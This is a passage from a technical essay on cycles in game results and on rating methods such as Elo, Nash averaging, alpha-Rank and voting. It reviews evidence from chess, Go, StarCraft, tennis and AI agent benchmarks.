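The comparison games show that the method doesn't find a spinning top in every game. In a pure Elo game, whose table is additive, the strongest remaining player always forms a cluster alone, so the shape is a thin line with no wide middle. In a cyclic disc game, a single cluster contains everyone.

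In Colonel Blotto, both sides secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. With six soldiers and three battlefields, a 2-2-2 split beats 4-1-1, which beats 3-3-0, which beats 2-2-2. Getting better at Blotto doesn't remove such cycles, because no way of dividing the soldiers is safe against all the others. Its strongest cluster is therefore wide, and Blotto doesn't have the spinning-top shape. This is evidence that only some games have a narrow top, so we can't assume a new game has one just because people play it competitively.

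Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, later applied their disc decomposition to the same tables. The largest term was transitive for Go and AlphaStar, while they class Blotto and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, as cyclic games. These results agree with the earlier division between games, but they describe each table as a whole and don't show whether cycles become rarer near the top.

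The shape also affects training. Suppose a learner keeps only its latest strategy and looks for a new one that beats it. In a layer that works like rock-paper-scissors, it can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever improving. If it keeps all three and looks for a strategy that beats them all, it has to find one from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this for layered games. Until training passes the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as that layer. After that, it must be at least as large as the lowest layer it still occupies. In their simulations, small populations tended to get stuck where cycles were common, while larger ones reached stronger play more reliably. Past the wide middle, a small population is enough. In a pure Elo game, a single strategy is enough from the start, since anything that beats it is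 stronger.

The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for its novel perspective but doubted whether any of the proposed follow-up work would be fruitful. According to the published meta-review, the paper was borderline and one reviewer still thought it was not ready.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, offer a different reason why strong players might form few cycles. They argue that similarity between players removes cycles, whether the players are strong or weak.

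A trait-performance model gives each player a list of traits, such as speed or a tendency to attack, and uses a fixed function of two players' traits to calculate the advantage of one over the other. We can take this advantage to be the log-odds of winning. *The Network HHD* (2020) explains that such models assume that all players' traits are independent draws from the same pool, and that swapping the two players reverses the advantage.

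In these models, a single number called ρ determines how cyclic a table is likely to be. It is the correlation between a random player's results against two random opponents, and it lies between 0 and 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, the table is additive. If ρ is 0, a good result against one opponent tells us nothing about the next. When n players all meet, the expected squared size of the cyclic component, as a share of the expected total, is

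(1 − 2ρ) × (n − 2)/n.

For eight players with ρ = 0.4, the share is 15%. With ρ = 0 it is 75%, the same share that luck alone produced among eight equal players.

The next step is to see what happens to ρ as the players become more alike. Suppose each player has two traits, a and b, measured as differences from the group's average, and the log-odds of i beating j are

(a_i − a_j) + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j).

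The first bracket is a difference in ratings, and the second is a cyclic term like the one in mElo2. If every trait difference shrinks tenfold, the first bracket also shrinks tenfold, but the second shrinks a hundredfold because it multiplies two small numbers. If the traits are independent and normally distributed, the cyclic term accounts for about half of the squared log-odds in a large pool when the standard deviation is 1, but only about 1% when it is 0.1.

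Cebra and Strang prove that in a wide class of games, where a small change in traits produces only a small and smooth change in results, a group of similar enough players usually has a nearly additive table. They reason that any smooth function is almost a straight line over a small enough range, and a straight-line performance function is just a difference in ratings.

The exception matters for trained programs. Comparing more similar players gives an almost additive table only if some small change in traits would improve results, and training may already have reached a point where no small change helps. We can represent such a point by replacing the first bracket with a difference in ratings, where each player's rating is −(a² + b²)/2, so that the average player is the strongest. When the traits become ten times more alike, the ranked part then becomes a hundred times smaller, as the cyclic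 part does, so the cyclic share stays at one half however similar the players are.

The advantages become tiny in that case. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical pairing is about 50.5% to 49.5%, a difference that would take a huge number of games to notice. But the example shows that a group can settle at its best strategy and remain as cyclic, in proportion, as before. Cebra and Strang contrast this with groups that selection pushes against a limit, such as runners who can't go any faster. More speed would still help them, so the ranked part continues to dominate.

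*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) extends the result from additivity to cycles. Under similar conditions, the probability that a group contains no cycle approaches 1 as its members become more alike. Part of the proof shows that three players can't form a cycle if the cyclic component makes up no more than a third of the squared total. In the table that Elo misranks, where A narrowly beats both B and C, the cyclic share is about 33.0%, just below this limit.

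They also simulated populations in which successful players have offspring with slightly different traits. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best strategy is at the edge of what is possible, the cyclic share quickly fell to zero. In stag hunt, a game about cooperation, it fell to about 1%. In chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, it first rose and then fell to roughly 10%. When offspring differed from their parents ten times as much, the share in chicken stayed at around 40%. One randomly generated game began entirely cyclic and ended at 6%. Making the offspring more varied was the only change that kept these random games from approaching additivity.

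This could explain what Czarnecki and colleagues saw even if strong play has no special property. Training and search may make the best programs similar, and similar programs form few cycles. Cebra and Strang mention evidence from Go that fits this explanation. Play was highly cyclic among agents trained to explore many kinds of strategy, but transitive among agents that DeepMind had trained to play well. The cycle among Go programs in the AlphaGo table also fits, since it included Zen, the only one of the eight programs that wasn't a version of AlphaGo. But one cycle is weak evidence, and both explanations could be partly right.

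The spinning-top hypothesis and the similarity argument differ most in what they imply about strong players who are unlike each other. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among them. The similarity argument makes no such prediction, and Cebra and Strang state that it can't explain rankings in diverse populations or in games where a small change in traits can sharply change the result. An AI and a human champion usually learned in very different ways and make different kinds of mistakes. Even if versions of the AI form a perfect ranking among themselves, and humans do too, the combined table may still contain cycles.

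### How far a superhuman program is from the top

Part of the claim that the top is narrow can be proved for games such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information or chance. A perfect player who takes each side equally often scores at least 50% on average against any opponent. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member more often than it beats it, so a perfect player cannot be in a cycle.

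This doesn't carry over to a player who is only close to perfect. Such a player, like the strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play, can keep losing to someone who knows that line but plays the rest of the game too badly to beat anyone else. F and A have this relation in the small table. Cebra and Strang note that researchers have found Go agents that defeat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs.

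A program rated above every human may still be far from perfect, because a rating measures only how far a player is from the others in its pool. Suppose the best human in some game is rated 3,000 and a program is rated 4,000. The results between the program and the humans would look the same whether perfect play were at 4,100 or 8,000. If perfect play were at 8,000, the program could be in the wide part of the spinning top, with the humans either there too or in the narrower part below.

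On small boards we can sometimes measure a program's distance from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studies Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so the paper sets perfect play to an Elo rating of zero and rates other programs relative to it. A program's rating then shows how far below perfect play it is, without any comparison to humans. Full-board Go has no perfect player to use as a reference, so we can measure a program's lead over the best human but not its distance from perfect play.

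## Testing for cycles among human players

Most of the evidence for the spinning-top picture comes from programs, which can play each other as often as a researcher likes. Most pairs of human players have met only a few times or never. With so few games, some cycles will appear by luck, so a test has to check whether there are more than luck would produce.

### How many cycles come from luck

If no pairing ends in a tie, three equally good players will form an apparent cycle by chance a quarter of the time. Eight equally good players make 56 sets of three, so we would expect about 14 apparent cycles even without cyclic skill.

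Unequal players form fewer. Suppose A is 100 points above B, B is 100 points above C, and their results follow Elo exactly. If each pair plays once, they form a cycle about 20% of the time. With gaps of 200 points this falls to about 10%, and with gaps of 100 points but 11 games per pair it falls to about 5%. No single percentage can therefore serve as the baseline for every game. The baseline depends on how close the players are and how often each pair has met, and we can estimate it by simulation:

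1. Fit Elo ratings to the real results.
2. Use those ratings to draw a random result for every game on the real schedule.
3. Count the cycles in the simulated results.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and compare the real count with the simulated ones.

If the real count is higher than nearly all the simulated ones, luck and Elo ratings together don't explain it. The comparison is slightly biased towards finding cycles, because ratings fitted to few games tend to be too far apart, and players with ratings further apart form fewer cycles by luck in the simulations.

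Professional tennis shows why cycle rates need to be compared with the rate expected by chance. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) groups two players who are about to meet with each opponent both have already faced. It finds that 12.37% of these trios are cyclic in the men's game and 13.87% in the women's, and calls cyclic dominance common. But a trio can count even if each pair has met only once. If every pair had met exactly once, a perfectly additive table with neighbours about 180 points apart would produce the men's figure, and one with gaps of about 160 points would produce the women's. The higher figure for women might then mean only that the players are more evenly matched. Pairs who have met more often should form fewer cycles by luck, so some of these cycles may be real, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

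Changes in skill are another source of false cycles. Suppose A beats B one year, B beats C a few years later, and C beats A later still, with the better player winning each time. Skill was additive throughout, but the combined results form a cycle. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, the balance between two tennis players can change dramatically over time. A simulation that gives each player one fixed rating doesn't account for such changes.

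### Tests that use more than the winner

The oldest test, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, counts cyclic triples. It treats a 51% win rate the same as a 99% one. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) instead measure how far the results are from additive. For each pair, they square the difference between the average result and the result predicted from fitted ratings, then multiply it by the number of games. They add these values up and compare the sum with the sums that luck would produce. Their main version is for results with a margin, such as points in basketball, and they report persistent cyclic structure among NBA teams. In their simulations, this kind of test detected cycles much more often than the older count.

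If every player has played every other, the test becomes more sensitive as players are added. By Singh and Davidov's approximate formula, if each pair among ten players has met twice, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a cyclic component about half as large as the random variation in a single game. With fifty players, it has the same chance of detecting one about a fifth as large as that variation.

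The test works only if the pairs who have played each other form closed loops, such as A playing B, B playing C, and C playing A. If A and C have never played, some set of ratings fits the three players' results perfectly, whatever they are. Singh and Davidov prove that their measure is always zero when there are no closed loops. A league has many such loops, while a website with hundreds of thousands of players may have few in which every pair has met often.

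A likelihood-ratio test compares a simple model with the same model plus extra parameters. Adding parameters can only improve the fit, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A third approach is to fit both models to some of the games and compare their predictions for the rest, where parameters that only fit noise make the predictions worse. This shows whether the richer model is useful with the available data, but even if it predicts worse, there may still be cycles that the data were too sparse to reveal.

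Apart from the count, all these tests look for departures from additivity, which can occur without a cycle and take fewer games to detect than a cycle does. Suppose three players form a cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time. About 70 games per pair would give us an 80% chance of showing that the log-odds around the triangle don't sum to zero. For the same chance of confirming the stronger player in all three pairs, we would need nearly 240 games per pair. If we picked these players because their record looked cyclic, we would also have to use new games for the test.

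### Rating bands in online chess

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* reports a study of over a billion human games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). Its tables use a sample of these games. The Lichess sample was 120,000 games a month, or about 1.4 million a year.

The study divides the rating scale into bands and treats each band as a single strategy, because most pairs of people on these sites never play each other. For every pair of bands, it averages the results of the games between them, giving equal weight to each colour arrangement. If one arrangement has no games, it uses the score that Elo predicts from the middle of each band. It then sorts the bands into Nash clusters, which group the strategies that share an equilibrium once stronger groups are removed, and counts the three-band cycles that pass through each band.

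Both measures peak at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and decline towards the top and bottom of the scale. The same shape appears in every year of Lichess games from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS games from 2019. These ratings are from the two websites, and a player's FIDE rating can be quite different.

Several problems with the design weaken the result's apparently strong support for the spinning-top picture. First, each band averages over its players' individual styles. If every band in a game contained equal numbers of players who always throw rock, paper or scissors, individuals would form perfect cycles at every level, but the bands would all score 50% against each other and the table would show no cycles.

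The method can also produce cycles by chance. The study finds that the largest Nash clusters contain around 50 bands. Even if such a cluster covered 1,000 rating points, its bands would average only about 20 points wide. A player with a 20-point advantage should score 52.9%, but the average score over 100 games between equal players has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If three neighbouring bands are 20 points apart and each pair has 100 games, the results will form a cycle about 13% of the time, even under a perfectly additive model.

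Empty cells have the opposite effect. Elo's predictions are additive, so cells filled with them can't form a cycle among themselves. The extremes of the scale have fewer games and therefore more empty cells, so filling them makes those regions look more transitive. A half-empty cell combines real games in which one band always had white with a prediction that ignores colour, which gives that band an unearned advantage. Bands of nearly equal strength are the most likely to form cycles by luck, and a band in the middle of the scale has such neighbours on both sides, while a band at either end has them on only one.

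Most of the games are also at the peak, which should reduce noise in each cell there and make false cycles less likely, so we can't tell from the design alone how large the net effect is. Simulating the same games from Elo, then filling the cells and counting in the same way, would show how much of the bulge the method produces by itself. The study doesn't make this comparison.

The remaining claim is about the rating bands, whose results depart from a strict ranking, most of all between 1300 and 1700. This pattern holds across eight years and two websites, so it isn't an accident of one sample, although a bias in the method would also repeat across them. It is compatible with a spinning top, but it doesn't establish that individual players rated 1500 form more cycles than those rated 2200.

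The study also suggests that many people get stuck at these ratings because they face many styles there and must learn to counter them all, for example by studying more openings. This is a conjecture, based on forum posts by players who feel stuck and on the overlap between the most common ratings and the peak in cycles. But a large number of players at 1500 doesn't show that they stopped improving there. Rating systems of this kind typically start all newcomers at the same number, which would itself put many players near it. Testing the idea would require following individual players to see whether those who face more varied opponents improve more slowly.

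### The same method in xiangqi

*JiangJun* applies the same method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi from the website PlayOK. The largest Nash clusters are again at middling ratings, and most three-way cycles pass through bands that win between 40% and 60% of their matchups.

All the objections to the chess study apply here, and the data are much sparser. Even if there were only 50 bands, they would form 1,225 pairs with about eight games each. The printed formula for empty cells also uses half the width of each band, where the chess study uses its midpoint. If the bands are equally wide, this would make every empty cell an even match. The formula is probably a misprint, since the text describes an ordinary Elo prediction, but if cells were actually filled this way, the Nash clusters would be much larger. The xiangqi profile therefore adds little to the chess result as evidence about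 people.

The paper also reports a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program trained against itself, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. The 54% result is weak evidence, because a program playing an equally strong opponent would score at least 54% over 100 games about a quarter of the time.

### Players who have met often

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands. Their disc decomposition splits a results table into parts that are each either ranked or cyclic. They applied it to games between strong Lichess players and to more than 1.7 million games from StarCraft tournaments. They repeated the analysis several times, each time requiring pairs of players to have met more often.

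In chess, the largest part was strongly transitive with a minimum of 60 or 70 games per pair, and fully transitive with a minimum above 80. StarCraft was less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. This fits the common view among players that StarCraft has more counter-strategies.

We would expect the change in chess if the apparent cycles at lower thresholds were mostly noise. But a higher threshold also removes pairs from the table, which breaks closed loops. If few enough loops remain, a transitive model could fit almost any results. The remaining pairs are unusual too, since both players are strong and have chosen to play each other dozens of times. So the chess result is good evidence against large cycles among these players, but weaker evidence about chess in general.

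In a second comparison, which used predictions of hidden results, the disc model improved on Elo most in the cyclic games among the program tables, Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker. Giving each player more numbers did not improve the predictions in Connect Four or the larger version of Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this. The gain on human StarCraft results was smaller than on the program tables. The paper shows these gains in graphs, without a figure for each game.

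They do give figures for constructed tables, which show how large the gain should be when cycles are present and the data are good. Each table below mixes the log-odds of an additive table with those of a cyclic one. The errors are the square roots of the reported mean squared errors on hidden entries, in percentage points.

| Additive share of the mixture | Elo | Disc model, one term | Disc model, two terms |
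|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Even when the table is three-quarters additive, two terms reduce the typical error to about a quarter of Elo's. The much smaller gain in human StarCraft means the cyclic part is weak, the results are too noisy for it to be estimated, or both. Bertrand and colleagues suggest the gain is smaller because of noise and missing entries.

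*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) provides stronger evidence that StarCraft results are not additive. Its model allows any pattern of matchups but limits the pattern's overall complexity, and it predicted professional StarCraft II results better than the Bradley–Terry model behind Elo. In the version that predicted best, more than 70% of triples of players violated stochastic transitivity.

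The 70% figure includes violations that are not cycles. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) distinguishes several grades of stochastic transitivity. The weak grade only rules out cycles. The strong grade requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A's chance against C is at least as high as both A's chance against B and B's chance against C. Lee and Chen use a condition of the strong kind. The earlier table, in which A narrowly beats both B and C, violates it despite having no cycle. If we drew the log-odds of every pairing at random, 75% of triples would violate the strong grade, but only 25% would be cycles. Small errors in the estimates can also cause violations when players are nearly equal. The better predictions are therefore more convincing evidence than the 70% figure.

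In professional tennis, Bradley–Terry predicted slightly better than the model that includes matchups. Among the human games in these studies, StarCraft provides the strongest reason to include matchups, while the chess and tennis results provide little reason to do so.

### The case for a single number

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* has the most extensive comparison of prediction methods. It covers six games that people play against each other, as well as Hearthstone decks and language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge which of two models gave the better answer. Each method updates its numbers after every game and then predicts the next one.

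The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the method gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. Glicko and TrueSkill, like Elo, use one number for strength, but they also track its uncertainty. Elo2k describes each player with two vectors of four numbers, so it can represent cycles.

| | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k |
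|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 |
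| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 |

In all six games between people, the best method rates each player's strength with a single number. Elo2k beats plain Elo in chess and Go, but TrueSkill beats both, so tracking uncertainty helped more than modelling matchups. A method that predicts from each pair's past results did much worse in the four human games where the paper reports its score, and its 0.682 in tennis was hardly better than a coin flip.

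This is the strongest empirical case for rating people with a single number. The data include 426,000 Go players and 185,000 chess players, and the methods had to predict games before using their results.

The paper explains the result by splitting a method's total loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed set of numbers, chosen after seeing all the games. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning those numbers as the games are played. A richer model lowers the first part but raises the second. For Elo, the average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, so four times as many games halve the limit. This holds even when the results are not additive and players' skills change, but there is no such guarantee for Elo2k.

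In the paper's experiments, the richer methods typically needed more than about 2,000 games per player to make up for the accuracy they lost while learning. Above that, Elo2k often beat Elo. It did so in Hearthstone, in AlphaStar's results and in the larger of two versions of Colonel Blotto. It also beat Elo on games between 480 people who had each played at least 5,000 games on a Go website. This is evidence that human Go results contain a pattern that a single rating doesn't capture, although the pattern need not be a cycle. Elo2k also won among very active players of chess variants, but that dataset combines eight variants, and a person may be better at some than at others. Chatbot Arena is the exception, because even the richer model's best fit is hardly better than Elo's despite plenty of data.

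The same paper reports that likelihood-ratio tests reject the Bradley–Terry model for all eight datasets. For the six human games, the test adds the two players' ratings from the other half of the data. Rejection in these games doesn't show that there are cycles, and its meaning is unclear. The Bradley–Terry model can already fit any rating for each player, so the only new information is the sum of the two ratings. Player order is also swapped at random, which reverses the log-odds but leaves the sum unchanged, so on average the sum can't improve the predictions, whether or not the results are additive. The very large test values, such as 193,411 for Go, must have some other cause, perhaps ratings that the software had not finished fitting.

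A second version of the test uses each player's current Elo rating, which changes from game to game. It also rejects the model for all eight datasets when Elo ratings are updated in large steps, though not for Renju or StarCraft when the steps are small. But players who improve or decline would cause a rejection even if their results were additive at every moment. For Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, the paper's main test uses a product of the kind in the disc model and does detect a departure from additivity, but neither dataset rates people.

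The case for a single rating is therefore that it predicts the results of games people actually play. Most of the chess games were between players whose ratings were within 20 percentile points of each other. A program's losses to one particular person, or to one unusual style, would hardly change an average over millions of such games.

An example in the paper shows that ratings can predict results well and still rank players in the wrong order. Five players are numbered from strongest to weakest, and a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. But only four pairs meet: 1 plays 2, 2 plays 4, 4 plays 5, and 3 plays 5. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of their games. Elo fits all four pairings perfectly and puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, which implies that player 3 has a 98% chance of beating player 2. The true chance is 40%. With 10,000 simulated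 games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings are far apart, so the wrong order looks certain. Testing the ratings on held-out games wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because those games come from the same four pairings.

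## Choosing the opponents from which the rating is computed

When a results table is additive, the choice of opponents affects only how precisely we can measure a rating. Apart from luck, a player gets the same rating from games against beginners as from games against champions. In other tables, the rating itself depends on the schedule and on who is in the pool. Playing more games doesn't remove either effect, so whoever chooses the pool and the schedule partly determines who comes first.

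### How a copy changes the ranking

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents. A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. As in rock-paper-scissors, all three get the same rating if all pairs meet equally often.

If a second copy of C joins the pool, B gains another opponent that it usually beats, and A gains another that usually beats it. B's average rises to 63%, while A's falls to 37%. The paper gives ratings of 63 for B, −63 for A and zero for both copies of C, although matching every average exactly would give about 72 for B and −72 for A. A still beats B nine times out of ten, but both sets of ratings rank B first in the pool and make it about a two-to-one favourite against A. With ten copies of C, B would be about 515 points above A, and Elo would give B a 95% chance of beating A.

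The schedule can have the same effect without any copies. If A and B each play C twice as often as they play each other, their ratings are the same as in the pool with two copies.

Real pools often contain near-copies. Seven of the eight programs in the AlphaGo table were versions of one program, so that program's good and bad matchups strongly influenced everyone's average. Copies can change ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C when each agent appears once, but only 63% when the pool contains ten copies of B.

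### Linking humans to programs

Humans and programs mostly play opponents of their own kind. Balduzzi and colleagues remark that agents trained far beyond human level can only really be evaluated against each other. If humans and programs never played each other, we could add 1,000 points to every program's rating without changing the predicted result of any game that had been played. The offset between the two groups' ratings therefore depends entirely on games between humans and programs.

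Fitted Elo ratings make each player's predicted total score equal the actual total, so the same holds for the programs' combined score. Each game between two programs adds one point to both the predicted and the actual combined score, so these games cancel out. The programs' predicted total against humans must therefore equal their actual total against humans.

Suppose two humans, G and H, both have a rating of 2500 from thousands of games against other people. A program P would score 90% against G but only 40% against H. P's rating then depends on which of them it plays.

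| P's human opponents | P's average score | P's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only G | 90% | 2882 |
| G and H equally often | 65% | 2608 |
| Only H | 40% | 2430 |

The choice of opponent changes the rating by about 450 points, and more games against the same person wouldn't reduce that difference. It also affects programs that have never played a human. If a second program, Q, scores 76% against P, its rating is 200 points higher than P's, so it could be 3082 or 2630, depending on which opponent was used to rate P. Neither number is evidence about how Q would do against G or H, because both rest on the assumption that Q's advantage over P also holds against humans.

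Luck adds further uncertainty. If a program's true score against a human is 80%, the standard error of the offset is about 137 points after ten games and about 43 after a hundred. If the programs win every game against humans, no finite offset fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. And if all the games between the groups are between one human and one program, no closed loop of results connects the groups, so it is impossible to test whether the offset depends on which human plays which program.

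### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a five-step method that ignores copies and computes each opponent's weight from the results.

1. Convert the results table into log-odds.
2. Imagine two choosers who each pick a team, meaning a set of probabilities for drawing one player from the pool. The first chooser's payoff is the average log-odds of the first team's player beating the second team's.
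3. Find the Nash equilibrium, a team that no other team beats on average.
4. If there are several, take the most evenly spread one, as in Nash clustering. This is the equilibrium with the greatest entropy.
5. Give each player its average log-odds against the equilibrium team.

The fourth step always gives a single answer, because any blend of two equilibria in this game is also an equilibrium, and only one equilibrium has the greatest entropy.

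For A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a probability of one third, and all three have a Nash average of zero. After we add the copy, A and B keep one third each, and the two copies of C get one sixth each. Every other agent therefore faces C's style as often as before, and all the averages remain zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies leaves the averages unchanged in any table.

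If the table is additive, the equilibrium consists of the top-rated player alone, or an equal mixture of players tied for the top. The Nash average then measures how far each player is from the best, and it ranks players in the same order as Elo. Players in the equilibrium always tie at zero, and no other player scores above zero, because adding such a player would improve the mixture.

Nash averaging also correctly ranks A first in the earlier table, where A narrowly beats both B and C. The equilibrium consists of A alone, so the method rates each player only on results against A. B and C have the same chance against A, so they tie for second even though B beats C 95% of the time.

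### Where Nash averaging goes wrong

A tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the ratings. In an example equivalent to one from Balduzzi and colleagues, player 1 beats player 2 about 82% of the time, player 2 beats player 3 about 82% of the time, and players 1 and 3 are almost even. If player 3 has a 50.1% chance of beating player 1, the three form a cycle and tie. If player 1 has the 50.1% chance, the equilibrium consists of player 1 alone, and player 2 drops from a tie for first to the equivalent of about 260 Elo points below player 1. Even after a hundred games between players 1 and 3, the ranking would depend largely on chance.

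Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker kind of stability, in which a team that was unbeatable before a small change is still nearly unbeatable after it. This helps with picking a strong team but not with ranking player 2.

The method also depends on having a good pool of players. It ignores copies, but one player with a new style can change everyone's average, as player F changed the Nash clusters earlier. The evaluator also can't choose the weights, for example to count results against a hundred professionals equally.

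If the strongest player in a pool of humans and programs is a program that beats everyone, Nash averaging rates each human only by their results against that program. It then relies even more than Elo on games between humans and programs, which are usually the scarcest. Nash averaging also needs a value for every pair of players. Filling the gaps with Elo's predictions, as the chess study did, would bring back the assumption of additivity.

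The equilibrium is also adversarial, because it gives weight to whatever opposition makes a player do worst. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the results of 25 language models on eight tasks, treating the tasks as opponents. GPT-4 came first on seven tasks, but Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, which left GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The Atari comparison

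In the best-known use of Nash averaging to compare programs with people, Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) took published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The 20 entries included a human baseline and a program that acts at random, and some programs appeared more than once because the data came from several papers. Each game has its own scoring system, so they rescaled the scores on each game to lie between 0 and 1.

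They first averaged each agent's scores over all 54 games. The human baseline averaged 0.470, and seven agents did better, the best averaging 0.755. The ordinary average therefore supports the claim that programs had passed the human baseline.

In Nash averaging, one side picks a mixture of agents to get high scores, and the other picks a mixture of games to keep those scores low. The equilibrium mixture of games included only five: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. On this mixture, the human tied for first place with four other entries at 0.354. The human also had the largest weight in the equilibrium mixture of agents, about 33%.

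Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection favoured games that programs of the time were good at, and that programs had not yet achieved better-than-human performance. The tie was expected, because every agent in the equilibrium mixture has the same Nash average. But the human's inclusion in the mixture means that for at least one weighting of the games, no program did better than the human, which limits the claim that programs were superhuman at Atari. The other 49 games had no weight, so the tie doesn't show that humans and programs were equally good overall.

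Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight programs and found a similar dependence on the pool. Nash averaging gave weight to four games and tied four programs for first place. When they added a human and a random player, the human replaced one of the four programs in the tie, and only one of the original four games kept any weight. Yet Rainbow, one of the programs that tied with the human, outscored the human on more than half of the games.

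*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined published scores for 20 agents, including the newer programs Agent57, MuZero and R2D2. By uniform average, the human ranks 18th, ahead of only an early program called DQN and the random player. Under the paper's own method, which builds on Nash averaging, the three newer programs tie for first place and the human ranks seventh. The human's tie for first in 2018 therefore depended on which programs were available at the time.

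Part of the human's fall in the uniform average comes from how the scores are rescaled. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's score sets the maximum of 1, which leaves the human with 0.027. In Skiing, the human has 0.981 and MuZero has 0.001. A single very high score can push everyone else's rescaled scores towards zero, so adding new agents can change how much each game affects the older agents' averages, even when their raw scores stay the same.

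### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the equilibrium with simulated evolution. Every member of a population starts with the same agent, and occasionally one member switches to another at random. Members then tend to copy whichever agent does better, until the new agent has either taken over or disappeared. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that the whole population uses it.

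In a population of m, a newcomer whose payoff is higher by Δ takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where α sets how strongly members prefer the better agent. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner's payoff is 2 higher than the loser's. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer that beats the current agent takes over about 18% of the time, while one that is no better takes over 2% of the time. The population spends a third of its time on each throw.

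The method represents cycles and also works for games with many players or different roles, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and there may be many to choose from. That advantage matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium is easy to compute.

But copies can also change alpha-Rank's results. In the pool with two copies of C, A loses to both copies, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. With a high α, it spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the others, so B appears best, just as it did under Elo. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, recommends a sufficiently high α so that the ranking matches the theory behind it. At a very high α, however, an agent that wins 51% of its games takes over the population almost as reliably as one that wins 99%. The size of the advantage then hardly affects the ranking, and small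 errors in win rates near 50% can change it.

### Equilibrium ratings for many players

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extends Nash averaging to games with many players. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a strategy for each player from a joint plan, and no player could gain on average by deciding before the draw to always use one particular strategy instead. A strategy's rating is its average payoff when the mediator draws it. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the method can reproduce Nash averaging.

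An exact equilibrium may never use the weaker strategies, which leaves them without a rating. Marris and colleagues solve this by allowing slightly imperfect equilibria that give every strategy some probability. A single setting moves the method gradually from the equilibrium to a uniform average, so an evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on the choice between them. Unlike Nash averaging, this method doesn't guarantee that adding copies of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged.

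They tested the method on the 2018–19 season of the Premier League, English football's top division. Chelsea did better against Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace against Leicester, and Leicester against Chelsea. All three finished even with Manchester City in their matches, and Manchester City was the only club that Liverpool failed to beat. The method gives the three clubs the same high rating as Manchester City, although Leicester and Crystal Palace were in the middle of the table. But each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so luck could easily have produced this cycle. Elo would average out much of that luck, while a rating based on an equilibrium can tie clubs for first place because of it.

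### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task serves as a voter, and its vote is a ranking of the agents by their scores on that task. A voting rule then combines the rankings. Scores on different tasks need no common scale, so one huge score can't outweigh everything else. The evaluator can also decide how much each task should count. However, the method ignores margins, so winning a task by one point counts the same as winning it by a thousand.

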